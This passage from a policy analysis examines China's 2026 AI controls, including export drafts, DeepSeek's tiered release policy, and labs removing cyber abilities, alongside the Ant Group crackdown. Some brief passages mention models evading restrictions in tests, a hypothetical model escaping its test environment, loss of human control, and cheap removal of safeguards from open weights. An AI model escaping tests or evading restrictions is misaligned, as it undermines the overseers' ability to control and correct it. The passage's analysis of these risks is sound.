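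The change in scope is more informative. Chinese regulators' earlier warnings tended to concern particular products. In July, for instance, the industry ministry reported a security risk in some versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Chan sees Chen's essay as a much broader warning about a general shift in the risks that AI creates for China. The essay had a precedent in the Party press in June, when People's Daily's *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026) called AI a "key variable" for national security. A warning about one product leads to a ban or a software update, but a warning about the technology as a whole is more likely to lead to new institutions, such as those Chen proposed.

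### Chen's remedies

The table lists Chen's proposals as reported by United Daily News's *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅* (2026), Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* (2026) and China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The last column is an assessment of whom each proposal would affect.

| Proposal | What Chen wants | Whom it would mainly affect |
|---|---|---|
| Party leadership | Party control of the internet and of data | Chinese platforms and labs |
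| Coordination | Joint work across departments and stronger security reviews | Chinese labs, if the reviews cover models |
| Risk monitoring | An AI security supervision platform, early warnings and regular guidance | Chinese companies and agencies; foreign attackers indirectly |
| Domestic technology | Chinese chips, development frameworks and software; shared data and computing networks | American suppliers; Chinese labs would gain |
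| Legislation | Laws on AI research, development, use and oversight | Chinese labs |
| Public mobilisation | New forms of publicity | Ordinary users |
| International cooperation | Fair and open international rules | Foreign governments |

Chen puts Party leadership first, but the CAC's existing powers make it hard to say what that would change. The principle that the "Party manages data" could remain a slogan, or it could justify closer supervision of what labs collect and where they send it, which would fit the accusation against Moonshot.

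Legislation could matter more, because a law on research and development would cover the unreleased models that the Interim Measures exempt. Chen asks for faster progress on such laws without describing their content. They could require labs to report their largest training runs or merely promise research grants.

The supervision platform is the most concrete new institution on the list, but its design is also undecided. Lianhe Zaobao reports that Chen wants it to help officials follow trends in AI, close loopholes quickly and publish regular guidance for companies and government departments. The platform could monitor deepfakes and hacking tools online without any information from labs such as Moonshot, but to detect dangerous models it would need information from the labs before release.

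Domestic technology is meant to counter American controls and would help the labs more than it constrained them, at least at first, but it could make them more dependent on the state. Chen supports national and local data pools and a computing network that moves work from eastern China to data centres in the west.

None of these accounts reports a call for central ownership of the labs. They are summaries, but journalists would almost certainly have reported a proposal from Chen, the minister of state security, to nationalise DeepSeek. He comes closest when, discussing Xi's ideas, he praises the "new national system" for its ability to mobilise resources, but companies can take part in that system and stay private. His programme as a whole would increase regulation and Party supervision, and it could lead to centralisation if officials used data or compute to choose between labs.

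### Jobs and social stability

Unrest can also arise without a hostile force stirring it up. Unemployment is an obvious possible cause, and Chinese officials have long treated it as politically sensitive. In August 2023, after youth unemployment reached 21.3%, the National Bureau of Statistics stopped publishing the figure for several months. When it resumed, it used a new measure that excludes students, and by that measure the rate was 18.9% in August 2025.

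These figures show that AI arrived when many young people were already looking for work. That increases the political risk, because graduates who can't find a job may blame AI even if the economy is more at fault. The figures can't show how many jobs AI has taken. The 2023 peak must have had other causes, because it came before the rule on generative AI took effect and before most Chinese people could use a domestic chatbot.

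Chinese AI policy does address employment. TC260 lists job losses among AI's effects on society. The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 covers employment and cooperation between people and machines in its section on public welfare. Under the plan, officials should also assess the risks to employment and steer innovation towards uses that create jobs. But the plan's main aim is still to spread AI, which could put people out of work. Beijing presumably expects the gains to outweigh the losses.

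If officials became seriously worried about unemployment, they would have more direct remedies than taking control of a lab. They could slow the use of AI in state-owned companies, make it harder to dismiss workers or pay firms to hire graduates. Employers can already download Qwen and run it themselves, so they don't need next year's model to automate office work. Owning Alibaba's AI team would do little to protect jobs unless the state also stopped the team from improving its models, which would damage growth. Fear of job losses could plausibly lead to slower adoption, but it is a weak reason for centralising the labs.

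Chen's silence on jobs is consistent with this. His passage on social governance covers bias, privacy, responsibility and outdated laws. The economic ministries are mainly responsible for employment, and a security minister would normally get involved once people protested.

### Chatbots that act like companions

China also regulates the social effects of humanlike AI services, which imitate a human personality and form an emotional bond with the user. A typical example is a companion app that plays the part of a girlfriend. Special rules for these services have applied since 15 July 2026.

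The CAC's draft of December 2025 shows that regulators were worried about addiction and psychological harm. The draft barred companies from designing services to replace users' social lives, control them psychologically or make them addicted. It required companies to watch for signs of dependence and step in if a user became addicted or showed extreme emotions. After two hours of continuous use, the app had to remind the user to take a break. If a user spoke clearly of suicide or self-harm, a staff member had to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

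The draft called for a special mode for minors, with time limits and reminders that the companion isn't real. They also needed a guardian's consent to use a service for emotional companionship. Companies had to carry out a security assessment once a service had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, so regulators were considering a service's reach as well as its harm to individuals.

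ByteDance and Alibaba reacted before the rules took effect. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that both planned to disable customised humanlike agents. Withdrawing a feature is often cheaper than monitoring its users' emotions, especially for a large company that earns most of its money elsewhere. The companies chose to do less and avoid trouble, much as they do with political questions.

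These duties protect consumers such as lonely teenagers. They also matter politically, because an AI companion that millions of people trust could influence their beliefs more effectively than an anonymous post. But the two big companies changed their products without a change of ownership or officials deciding what models they could train. Product rules therefore seem to be enough when the worry is about a product for the public.

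### Is political security the real motive?

One possible reading of this record is that Beijing cares about political security and uses "safety" mainly as a more respectable word for it. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report, finds that Chen sees AI's risks mostly as matters of political control, technological sovereignty and rivalry. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, told the New York Times that China doesn't treat AI safety as a shared humanitarian mission. In his view, Beijing was making clear before its talks with Washington that it would never trade political security for an international safety agreement.

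The filing tests cover subversion but not biological weapons. This is the best support for the view that the rules are meant for political control, since rules with only that aim would look roughly the same.

Chen's ordering is weaker evidence, because he says he is following Xi's general doctrine, the "holistic approach to national security", which makes political security the foundation of every other kind. It would be startling if a minister of state security did not put it first.

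Chen's frankness also counts against the idea that talk of safety is only a cover for political aims. He says openly that AI threatens the political system, and he has no need to disguise this as concern about accidents, because protecting Party rule is a respectable aim in Chinese politics. The idea makes more sense for speeches to foreign audiences, who are more receptive to "human control" than to "ideological security".

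On the other reading, officials really do have both worries, and *anquan* lets the same institutions handle them. The CAC released the TC260 framework the day after its magazine published Chen's essay. Martin notes that the framework names loss of control as a core risk, so one agency publicized both concerns within two days. Chen's supervision platform could also serve both, tracking forged videos for his ministry and escaped agents for the engineers. The cyber risk he raises is hard to dismiss as a pretext, since Western intelligence agencies describe much the same danger.

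The Party press also mixes the two. In August, the People's Daily commentary *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径* (2026) explained Xi's demand for human control of AI. It says that algorithms must not replace human judgement of values, and that technology must not become a tool for manipulating society. This could be a warning about autonomous systems, but it also fits the cognitive warfare Chen describes.

The second reading fits better, but two concerns that share a word and an institution don't necessarily get equal attention. The ministries also don't need to agree on what they fear to support a new platform. Chen can worry about the regime while TC260's experts worry about deceptive models. The agency that runs the platform will decide what its staff look for. If that agency is the CAC or Chen's ministry, staff will probably put political content first when time and money are short.

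### Evidence that would separate the two

Limits on open-weight models would not show whether the state's motive was AI safety or political control, because officials worried about political content would want them as much as officials worried about weapons would.

The supervision platform will be a better test of officials' motives. If it collects posts, accounts and forged videos, it will be a tool for managing opinion. If labs have to send it the results of tests for hacking or biological weapons capabilities, officials must care about more than politics. It will also help to know whether the platform employs biologists and security engineers or only censors.

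An even clearer case would be a lab's model that follows the official line perfectly and has no public users, but keeps breaking out of its test environment. A government concerned only with public opinion would have no reason to interfere. If officials still ordered the lab to stop using the model, the reason would probably be fear of the technology itself.

AI accidents would force officials to choose between safety and political security. Other labs can avoid repeating a serious failure only if they know about it, and a foreign government may need to know too. But news of the failure could also embarrass the Party or cause panic at home. Officials who put safety first would quickly share the technical details with at least the other labs, even if they kept them from the public. Hiding the failure from the labs as well would mean officials had put political security first.

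## The controls placed on advanced models in 2026 and the reasons given

China's content rules apply when a company offers AI to the Chinese public. In 2026 the government also began to address who outside China may obtain the most advanced Chinese models and the technology behind them. Most of these controls are still proposals. By early December the only new export rule in force was a requirement to register certain AI technologies before sending them abroad.

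Over the same months, several labs weakened their models' hacking abilities or withheld the weights, though no published rule required either. If officials privately asked for these restrictions, they had already begun to centralise control by making some of the decisions about release.

### The July talks with Alibaba and ByteDance

*China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies to discuss restricting access to the country's leading models. According to Reuters' sources, officials were also considering whether to use the national security law against people who steal or leak Chinese AI technology. In November the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote in a joint report that Beijing had reportedly considered limiting overseas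 access to its best models. This claim may come from the same press reports, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The reported concern with theft and leaks is specific enough to help in judging motives. A law against theft protects whoever owns the technology. It would also keep a dangerous model away from some criminals, but it would not stop a paying customer from misusing the model or a lab from losing control of it.

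The timing also suggests that rivalry with the United States was a motive. The American government had recently barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using some of Anthropic's models, then lifted the ban. Chinese officials had seen it treat access to a model as a matter of national security and may have wanted the same power.

Zafar reports that Anthropic's Mythos had also made officials worry about the safety of China's own networks, and Chen Yixin's essay later confirmed this. But limits on access to Qwen wouldn't protect a Chinese power station from an American model. They make sense as a safety measure only if officials expected Chinese models to become as dangerous soon, which was reasonable by the autumn.

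Protecting technology is therefore the better explanation for the talks. The talks may have led to the October export draft, although the draft is based on trade law rather than the national security law.

### What the October draft would ban and restrict

The draft would add 40 technologies to China's export control list: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. Xie and Huang report that China would ban the export of 14 and restrict the other 26. The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public had until 15 November to comment, and the bans and licences will apply only once the ministries adopt a final list.

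The proposed ban covers tools that generate malicious code. With a licence, a company could still export AI tools that find software flaws. The distinction is sensible and suggests that the drafters had considered misuse, because defenders need to find flaws as much as attackers do, while far fewer people have a legitimate use for a program that keeps rewriting a virus.

The limits on large models are harder to explain as a safety measure. Ding and Anderson report that models deemed "world-leading" could face restrictions on overseas deployment. That describes a model's rank, and a model can lead the world in translation without being dangerous to anyone. The commerce ministry's spokesperson also promised to take technologies off the list when they are no longer advanced. An old model that can write malware is still able to write malware after better ones appear. (There is a partial defence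 of the ministry here, because controlling an outdated technology does little good if attackers can get something better elsewhere.)

The solar controls are another reason for doubt. The ministry cited national security as a reason for controlling the manufacture of silicon wafers as well as hacking tools, and its spokesperson pointed to the growing use of solar technology in spacecraft, defence and unmanned equipment. Both may have military uses, but China also has a large commercial lead in solar manufacturing, which a ministry of commerce would want to keep. The spokesperson called the revision routine and said other major economies also had export controls.

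The commerce and science ministries issued the draft after consulting research institutes, industry bodies and the main companies. Neither the Cyberspace Administration of China nor the Ministry of State Security signed it. The choice of ministries fits a technology policy motive a little better than a safety one, although the commerce ministry handles export controls whatever their purpose.

Events before the draft support the misuse explanation. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits by itself, about as well as Mythos Preview. Around the end of that month, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The committee wants Washington to act against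 Chinese models and chose its examples accordingly, but such events would worry Chinese officials too.

However, the draft would have done little about either of them, because it exempts technology that companies have already made public. Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees the cyber abilities of Chinese models as strategic assets. His reading explains the limits on "world-leading" models well. Fear of misuse better explains the ban on malicious-code tools, since a government that only wanted to profit from such tools would have licensed them.

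### Downloads, overseas servers and online services

The effect on foreign customers depends on how they access the model. The spokesperson's test was whether a restricted technology moves from China to another country. A company that answers foreign users' questions from a server in China doesn't move its model abroad, however much they use it. The table is based on the spokesperson's answers and MOFCOM's announcement.

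| How a foreign user gets a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Downloads weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| Downloads weights from a new open release | Automatic licence for the lab |
| Has the model installed on servers abroad | Export licence needed |
| Uses a copy on the Chinese company's own overseas cloud | Automatic licence possible |
| Uses an app, a website or a programming interface (API) | Outside the controls |
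| Uses a light version that runs on a local device | Outside the controls |

The strictest treatment applies to a fairly narrow kind of business, in which a lab gives a foreign customer a copy of a leading Chinese model to run on its own servers. A foreign bank might want this so that customer data never leaves the building, but the lab couldn't see what the bank did with the valuable model it had handed over. If the lab ran the same model on its own cloud in that country, it could monitor use and make copying harder. The spokesperson gave this as the reason for treating cloud services less strictly, describing their risk as relatively controllable.

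The automatic licence for open weights is inconsistent with two possible reasons for this rule, preventing misuse and keeping the model from competitors. It would let a lab release the model to everyone, including the foreign bank, the bank's competitors and hackers, but the lab would need a full licence to sell a private copy to a single known customer.

The exemption helps the labs' business abroad and also serves China's diplomacy. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and the spokesperson promised more help for technology sharing among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. The draft also exempts computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad, chips that they have made there, and joint research using foreign resources, which would help labs that depend on foreign computing power.

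Officials may also have considered the danger of open weights and accepted it. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that Beijing could use legal or other means to stop Chinese companies from releasing weights. It concludes that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, since they allowed it. That is probably right about the outcome, but it assumes that somebody weighed each release. Ministries can also fail to act because they disagree or haven't noticed. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) found that government support had played a substantial part in the success of Chinese open-weight models, with no guarantee that it would continue.

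### Registration, the part already in force

While the list is still a draft, companies must register before exporting any technology on it. This applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad or licenses it for use there, and when the technology's owner or controller becomes a foreign entity, which covers the sale of a whole start-up. It also applies to exports begun but not finished by 16 October, and the ministry can add further cases by notice.

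Each exporter decides whether its technology is on the list. A cautious lab will therefore register when in doubt, and the ministry will learn about more exports than the rules cover. The spokesperson said one aim of registration was to help officials understand the demand for exports, manage exports better and guard against possible risks.

DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration within six days of the announcement, according to Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. ChinaTechNews notes that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models, so registration gave them nothing new. The registration's main practical effect was probably to calm foreign customers and investors who had read about export controls a few days earlier.

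Six days would be a very short time for officials to examine two labs' models for dangerous abilities, and the main items on the registration form concern the deal. Those items would suit a ministry that wants to track where Chinese technology is going. The form is especially ill-suited to open releases, because it includes questions about the recipient, and a lab that publishes weights can't know who will download them.

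Registration has had little effect on what labs do so far, but it could make later controls easier to enforce, since officials will know which companies export which technologies and to whom. That information would help them control dangerous exports or protect an industrial lead, so registration is weak evidence of which motive is behind it. The stated interest in export demand makes industrial management more likely.

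### The NDRC's promise of safety standards

In early November the NDRC said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers. According to Ding and Anderson, an NDRC official said that people now broadly agreed on AI's opportunities and risks, and that China intended to build security measures into AI development.

The phrase "during development" matters because a standard for developers could cover a model that is still in training or that a lab uses only internally. The filing rules take effect when a company offers a service to the public, and the export draft when technology leaves the country. A government worried about loss of control would need the earlier coverage. The standard would also address the complaint in the CAC's magazine that labs build first and add safety later.

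But the official did not name a specific danger, and "security measures" could mean protection against hackers, tests for weapons knowledge or cleaner training data. The NDRC's job is to promote economic growth, so it may want standards because hospitals and factories won't buy AI they don't trust. The announcement also came only weeks after the export draft and during a run of alarming news about American models, so its timing does little to show the motive.

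The NDRC has stated its intent but not yet imposed any control. Catastrophic risk and confidence in the industry are equally plausible motives here, and the published standards should show which matters more. If they include thresholds for hacking or biological capabilities, they will go beyond the 2025 filing standard, which had none.

### Weaker hackers and withheld weights

Chinese companies changed some of their models faster than the government changed its rules. Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ding and Anderson report that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot were worse at cyberattacks and better at cyber defense.

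Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, gave a safety reason at an event in Hong Kong. He said the cyber abilities of models, and soon their biological ones, would "reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm". He had worked at OpenAI, so he was familiar with this reasoning before he joined Tencent.

Removing an ability suits open-weight models because other safeguards are less reliable once someone downloads the weights. A company that runs a chatbot can check each request and block the suspicious ones, but that filter stays on the company's servers. A model can also learn to refuse dangerous requests, but according to the House Homeland Security Committee, stripping safeguards from an open-weight model costs a few thousand dollars of computing. If the model never learned much about attacking networks, a hacker has to teach it, which takes more work. Xiaojian Li, who founded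 the safety company Fangcun AI, called leaving offensive cybersecurity material out of training a good balance of cost and effectiveness, but said it wasn't perfect and that no known method removes the risk completely.

The companies also had commercial reasons. The security firm CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. A lab whose model becomes known as a tool for criminals may lose foreign customers and give Washington a reason to ban it. Mint reports that Chinese models have also tried to get around restrictions in controlled tests, which could make them harder to sell to foreign companies as agents.

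Alibaba went further in one respect and released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, so users could no longer download the full version and alter it. A safety regulator would want this change most, since a lab can fix, restrict or withdraw a model that stays on its own servers.

Alibaba may also have withheld the weights of its best model so that it could charge for it. The company runs a large cloud business, and customers who can't download the model have to use it as a paid service. New licences for some other Chinese models require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, so the industry seems to have been looking for ways to earn more from models it once gave away. On 4 December Alibaba opened the weights of a smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B. Giving away small models and selling the biggest one is a common business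 practice, though it also keeps the most dangerous weights from being released. Alibaba hasn't stated a safety reason, so the commercial explanation is a little stronger.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek has published by far the most detailed safety reasons of any of these companies. On 3 December it posted a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic risk" on its website. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026), the policy starts from a growing body of research suggesting that frontier models may be able to cause systemic harm.

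The four risks the policy covers are cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek defines loss of control as people losing the ability to steer a model reliably, change it or shut it down. It defines harmful manipulation as large-scale attempts to change what people believe or do through persuasion or deception. This definition overlaps with Chen's "cognitive warfare", but the policy doesn't list political content as such among the four risks, which suggests that DeepSeek didn't write it only to please the censors.

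For each risk, DeepSeek assesses what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether safeguards reduce the danger enough. It treats a model that can deceive people differently from one that also tends to. It then compares the model with others and assigns it to one of three levels.

| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Allowed after the normal safety assessment |
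| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, strict safeguards, tests without protective filters and approval by an internal committee; DeepSeek also considers releasing in stages |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Not allowed unless the analysis shows a documented safety margin below the red lines |

A model gets a separate level in each area, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains. A model that is strong in mathematics but weak in biology would not reach L3 for biological risk. Separate levels are a better test of danger than the export draft's "world-leading" standard, at least if the draft measures overall ability.

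A weakness of comparing a model with others is that its level can fall without the model becoming any less dangerous. Suppose that on a test of hacking ability the strongest open-weight model scores 60 and the best closed model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 70 would be at L2 and need special approval. If another lab then released an open-weight model that scores 75, DeepSeek's model would drop to L1, although it would be as useful to a hacker as before.

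This makes some sense, since a hacker could download the other lab's model instead. But if every lab used the same policy, each risky release would make the next one easier. Progress in closed American models would also raise the bar for L3. The policy therefore depends heavily on the red lines, which are supposed to mark unacceptable harm regardless of what other labs do. Cheng (2026) points out in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that the industry has not yet worked out how to measure a safety margin against a red line.

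If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it won't go ahead with the release. It can pause, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). The supervising committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams such as safety, law, policy and product, and can invite outside experts. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will reliably keep safety promises they wrote themselves once those promises lose them business.

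The policy leaves the choice to DeepSeek. The committee is made up of its own staff, and the documented safety margin is an internal record. In the same document, DeepSeek says it will continue to publish open weights, the practice that made it famous, so it evidently hopes to manage the danger without ending open releases.

### Voluntary, anticipatory or instructed

Some of this caution began before the October draft. The South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek had tested its models for such risks, though Chinese labs did not publish the results at the time. Z.ai held its security reviews in August 2026. DeepSeek then had an outside organisation, Concordia AI, evaluate its V4 Pro model, and Concordia AI published the results on 25 November, eight days before the policy appeared. These actions suggest that the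 companies had some worries of their own.

The American labs also set an example. 刘 reports that OpenAI said in November that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. A Chinese lab that published nothing would have looked careless beside them. European law may also have mattered. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models lists almost the same four dangers as DeepSeek and also calls them "systemic risks". A company with users in Europe has good reason to use terms that European regulators will recognise.

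The export draft more easily explains the changes at Tencent and Moonshot. Under the draft, a company could get a licence for a restricted technology but not for a banned one. If officials decided that a model was a tool for generating malicious code, its maker might be unable to publish the weights, despite the generous rules on open source. Each exporter also has to judge whether its technology is on the list, so the safest course for a lab that sells abroad is to make a model that is clearly too weak at hacking to be covered.

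Tencent and Moonshot released their models within weeks of the draft, which seems quick for a response, but they could have known roughly what it would say months before the public did. The ministries had consulted leading companies beforehand, and officials had met some of them in July. If the labs removed hacking material during the main part of training, they probably started before October.

Officials may also have instructed the labs privately. Chinese officials often make their wishes known in meetings, and a company that has just had such a meeting may describe its next decision as voluntary. But a single instruction to all the labs should have produced similar responses, and theirs differed. Tencent and Moonshot weakened an ability, Alibaba withheld its weights, Z.ai warned organisations about flaws and then opened its model anyway, and DeepSeek published a policy that still allows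 open release. Differences like these would be likely if each company guessed what officials wanted and balanced that against its own business interests.

The best explanation for Tencent and Moonshot is therefore anticipation, and for DeepSeek it is a mix of its own concern and pressure from several governments. If regulators later gave DeepSeek's three levels legal force and replaced its committee with an official, the state would decide on each release, which it has so far left to the labs.

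### State money, the Manus sale and travel advice

Some of the clearest state decisions about AI companies in 2026 had little to do with dangerous models. In December 2025, Meta announced that it would buy Manus, an AI start-up, for $2 billion. The commerce ministry began investigating the deal in January, and in April regulators stopped Meta from completing the purchase.

Among these measures, the Manus decision is one of the few clear examples of centralisation. The state decided who could own a particular company, and its owners lost a sale they wanted. Fear that a foreign owner could take the technology, staff and future profits out of China explains the decision much better than AI safety does, because Meta's ownership wouldn't have made Manus's products more likely to escape human control. The registration rule now covers this kind of sale, so officials should hear about the next one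 before it happens.

The state AI fund's small voting stake in DeepSeek has a similar explanation. Angela Zhang, a law professor who wrote about the planned deal in The Wire China, thinks the state wants to coordinate DeepSeek's products with the rest of the Chinese supply chain. She links the fund's purpose to its origin in early 2025, when it started with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) from the third of China's state semiconductor funds, which exist to reduce the country's dependence on foreign chips. DeepSeek has adapted its V4 models to Huawei's processors, and each developer who builds on those models is a possible customer for Chinese hardware.

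State ownership could even weaken safety regulation. Discussing American proposals for public stakes in AI labs, Zhang warns that a government with money in a company may hesitate to act against it on safety or competition. The same conflict of interest could arise in Beijing. An official deciding whether to halt a dangerous DeepSeek model would also be deciding whether to damage a state investment and the market for Huawei's chips.

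The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that they might reveal confidential information, or that the American government might detain them and use them in negotiations. The advice puts pressure on individuals, but it is a way to guard knowledge and would not make any model safer, except perhaps by keeping dangerous methods from spreading.

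These cases make it harder to attribute the export controls to safety concerns. Beijing was already protecting AI companies, technology and staff from the United States when it proposed the October draft, and most of the draft continues that effort. The ban on malicious-code tools is the main exception among the state's measures.

### The measures and their likely motives

The judgements in the last column allow for mixed motives and name the one with the best support.

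| Measure and status in early December 2026 | Form of control | Stated reason | Best-supported motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| July talks on access to advanced models (reported) | None yet; could lead to state decisions on access | Theft and leaks, according to unnamed sources | Protecting technology |
| Ban on exporting malicious-code tools (proposed) | State decision on export | Preventing misuse; human control of AI | Catastrophic risk, mainly misuse |
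| Limits on deploying "world-leading" models abroad (proposed) | State decision on export | Safe and controllable AI | Protecting technology |
| Registration before export (in force) | Filing | Understanding export demand; guarding against risks | Industrial management |
| NDRC safety standards (announced) | None yet; probably rules or tests for developers | Building security into development | Unclear: catastrophic risk or confidence in the industry |
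| Weaker hacking abilities at Tencent and Moonshot (done) | Company decision | Possible harm, according to Tencent's chief scientist | Fear of misuse, strengthened by the export draft |
| Alibaba's withheld flagship weights (done) | Company decision | No safety reason reported | Probably commercial |
| DeepSeek's release policy (published) | Company decision | Four systemic risks | Catastrophic risk, with an eye to regulators |
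| State AI fund's stake in DeepSeek (completed) | State stake | Self-sufficiency, the fund's general aim | Industrial policy |
| Blocked sale of Manus to Meta (in effect) | State decision on ownership | Followed a commerce ministry investigation | Protecting technology |
| Advice against travel to the United States (reported in 2025) | Informal pressure on staff | Leaks and possible detention | Protecting technology |

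## How Beijing has responded to risky private industries before

The AI controls of 2026 are too new, and too many are still drafts, to show how far Beijing would go if it became seriously worried about its labs. There is a longer record of how it has treated other private industries. Between 2018 and 2021, officials confronted a finance company they considered out of control, a tutoring industry they blamed for strain on families, and a scientist who had edited human embryos. They acted forcefully each time but did not nationalise the businesses or laboratories involved.

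### Ant Group and the platform crackdown

Ant Group, a payments and lending company affiliated with Alibaba, was due to start trading in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. Investors expected a valuation of about $310 billion, which would have made Ant worth more than any of China's four biggest state-owned banks (McGregor 2020, *China's markets welcome homegrown tech*). Regulators stopped the listing two days before trading was due to start.

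Chinese regulators had been worrying about companies like Ant for more than a year. In July 2019 the central bank proposed rules to limit the risks of large groups that had moved into finance, according to a timeline in the South China Morning Post, and it issued the final version in September 2020. The rules required such groups to be licensed as financial holding companies. This was a conventional worry, because a company that lends on a huge scale without a bank's capital can fail more easily than a bank, and others may lose money when it does.

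The timing had more to do with Jack Ma, Ant's co-founder. The securities regulator gave the listing its final approval on 21 October (The Business Standard, *Timeline*). Three days later Ma told bankers and regulators in Shanghai that "outdated supervision" was stifling innovation and that Chinese banks had a "pawnshop mentality" (Elegant and Chandler, 2020). On 2 November the central bank and three other regulators summoned him. They also warned that Ant would have to accept the same limits on capital and borrowing as banks (Fortune, 2020). The next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, on the grounds that the change in supervision might leave Ant unable to meet its requirements (Shi, 2020).

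The regulators made their demands of Ant because of financial risk, but they probably acted that week because of the speech. Of the cases here, this one best fits the regime-security motive, because the founder of a company about to outgrow the state banks had publicly attacked the state's regulators.

Chinese regulators dealt with Ant Group through regulation, and their demands did not require it to sell itself to the state. In the People's Bank of China's December 2020 statement, *PBC Deputy Governor Pan Gongsheng Answers Press Questions on Regulatory Talks*, the regulators accused Ant of defying compliance rules, shutting out rivals and harming consumers. They cited the Party leadership's decision to prevent "disorderly capital expansion" and told Ant to return to its origins in payments, get a licence for its credit-reporting business and set up a financial holding company with enough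 capital. By April 2021, the plan was for the whole group to become a holding company under the central bank's oversight, according to Caixin Global's *Ant Group to Remake Itself to Fall in Line With Regulators* (2021).

In the same period, regulators also fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in the United States. The campaign wound down in July 2023, when regulators fined Ant and its affiliates 7.123 billion yuan ($984 million). They said they had dealt with most of the problems and would move to "normalised supervision" (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023).

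### Golden shares and the cost of the crackdown

The state bought tiny stakes in some platform companies. On 4 January 2023 an entity under the investment fund of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) bought 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary, which appointed a new director with the same name as a mid-level CAC official. People familiar with the deal told the Financial Times that the CAC wanted tighter control over content on Alibaba's web browser and its video site, Youku (report carried by The Irish Times, 2023).

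Such stakes are known as "golden shares" because they can carry rights far beyond their size. In 2016 China's media regulator advised state investors to ask for at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content, but it is unclear what rights they got in many later deals. The Alibaba business involved earned only about 4% of the group's revenue, according to Global Finance. The state already had golden shares in ByteDance and the video company Kuaishou, as The Standard's *Chinese govt to take golden shares in tech giants Alibaba and Tencent* reports.

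The CAC bought a stake in the Alibaba business that shows people videos and web pages, which fits the motive of preventing uncontrolled information. A board seat there would give it little say over how another part of the group trains Qwen. The CAC bought the stake while Beijing was relaxing its campaign against the platforms, so the state was still seeking influence over them even as policy loosened.

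The crackdown cut the companies' market value by billions (Chen and Liu, 2023, *Ant Group gets 'very manageable' $984 million fine*). A December 2024 commentary in The Diplomat blames the wider expansion of regulation for much greater damage. It says the number of start-ups fell from over 51,000 in 2018 to a projected 260 in 2024. Yuan-denominated venture funds raised $5.38 billion in 2024, compared with $125 billion in 2017.

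These figures probably exaggerate the effect. Both peaks came at least two years before the Ant affair, and tension with the United States was also driving foreign investors away. Wang reports in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8% of Chinese venture capital deals by value in 2018 to roughly 20% in 2023. Wang also says that about 80,000 Chinese AI companies have closed in the past two years, so it is hard to believe that founders started only 260 companies of any kind in 2024.

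### When Beijing tightens and when it loosens

The Carnegie Endowment attributes both the crackdown and its end to changes in China's economic growth and its confidence in its own technology. From 2017 to early 2020, China saw itself as catching up, so the state invested heavily in AI and regulated it little. China then grew more confident, partly because its companies dominated facial recognition, and its economy grew 8.4% in 2021, so it seemed able to withstand strict regulation. In late 2022, ChatGPT showed that China had fallen behind, American chip controls threatened to keep it behind, and growth dropped to about 3%, so officials relaxed their control.

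DeepSeek's success in early 2025 restored China's confidence in its AI, but the economy did not recover. The Carnegie Endowment's own figures suggest that these two drivers of policy, technological confidence and economic growth, had diverged once before, although it treats the split as new and therefore hard to predict from. In the first period, growth was steady at around 6.5%, China still felt behind in AI, and policy was loose. If technological confidence matters more than growth, as that period suggests, the labs can expect tighter control now.

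A single period is weak evidence, and the theory doesn't fully explain the second period. Regulators halted Ant's listing in 2020, when the economy grew only 2.3%, before the strong rebound. The theory explains how much pressure Beijing puts on an industry over several years better than it predicts when Beijing will act against a company.

### The tutoring ban

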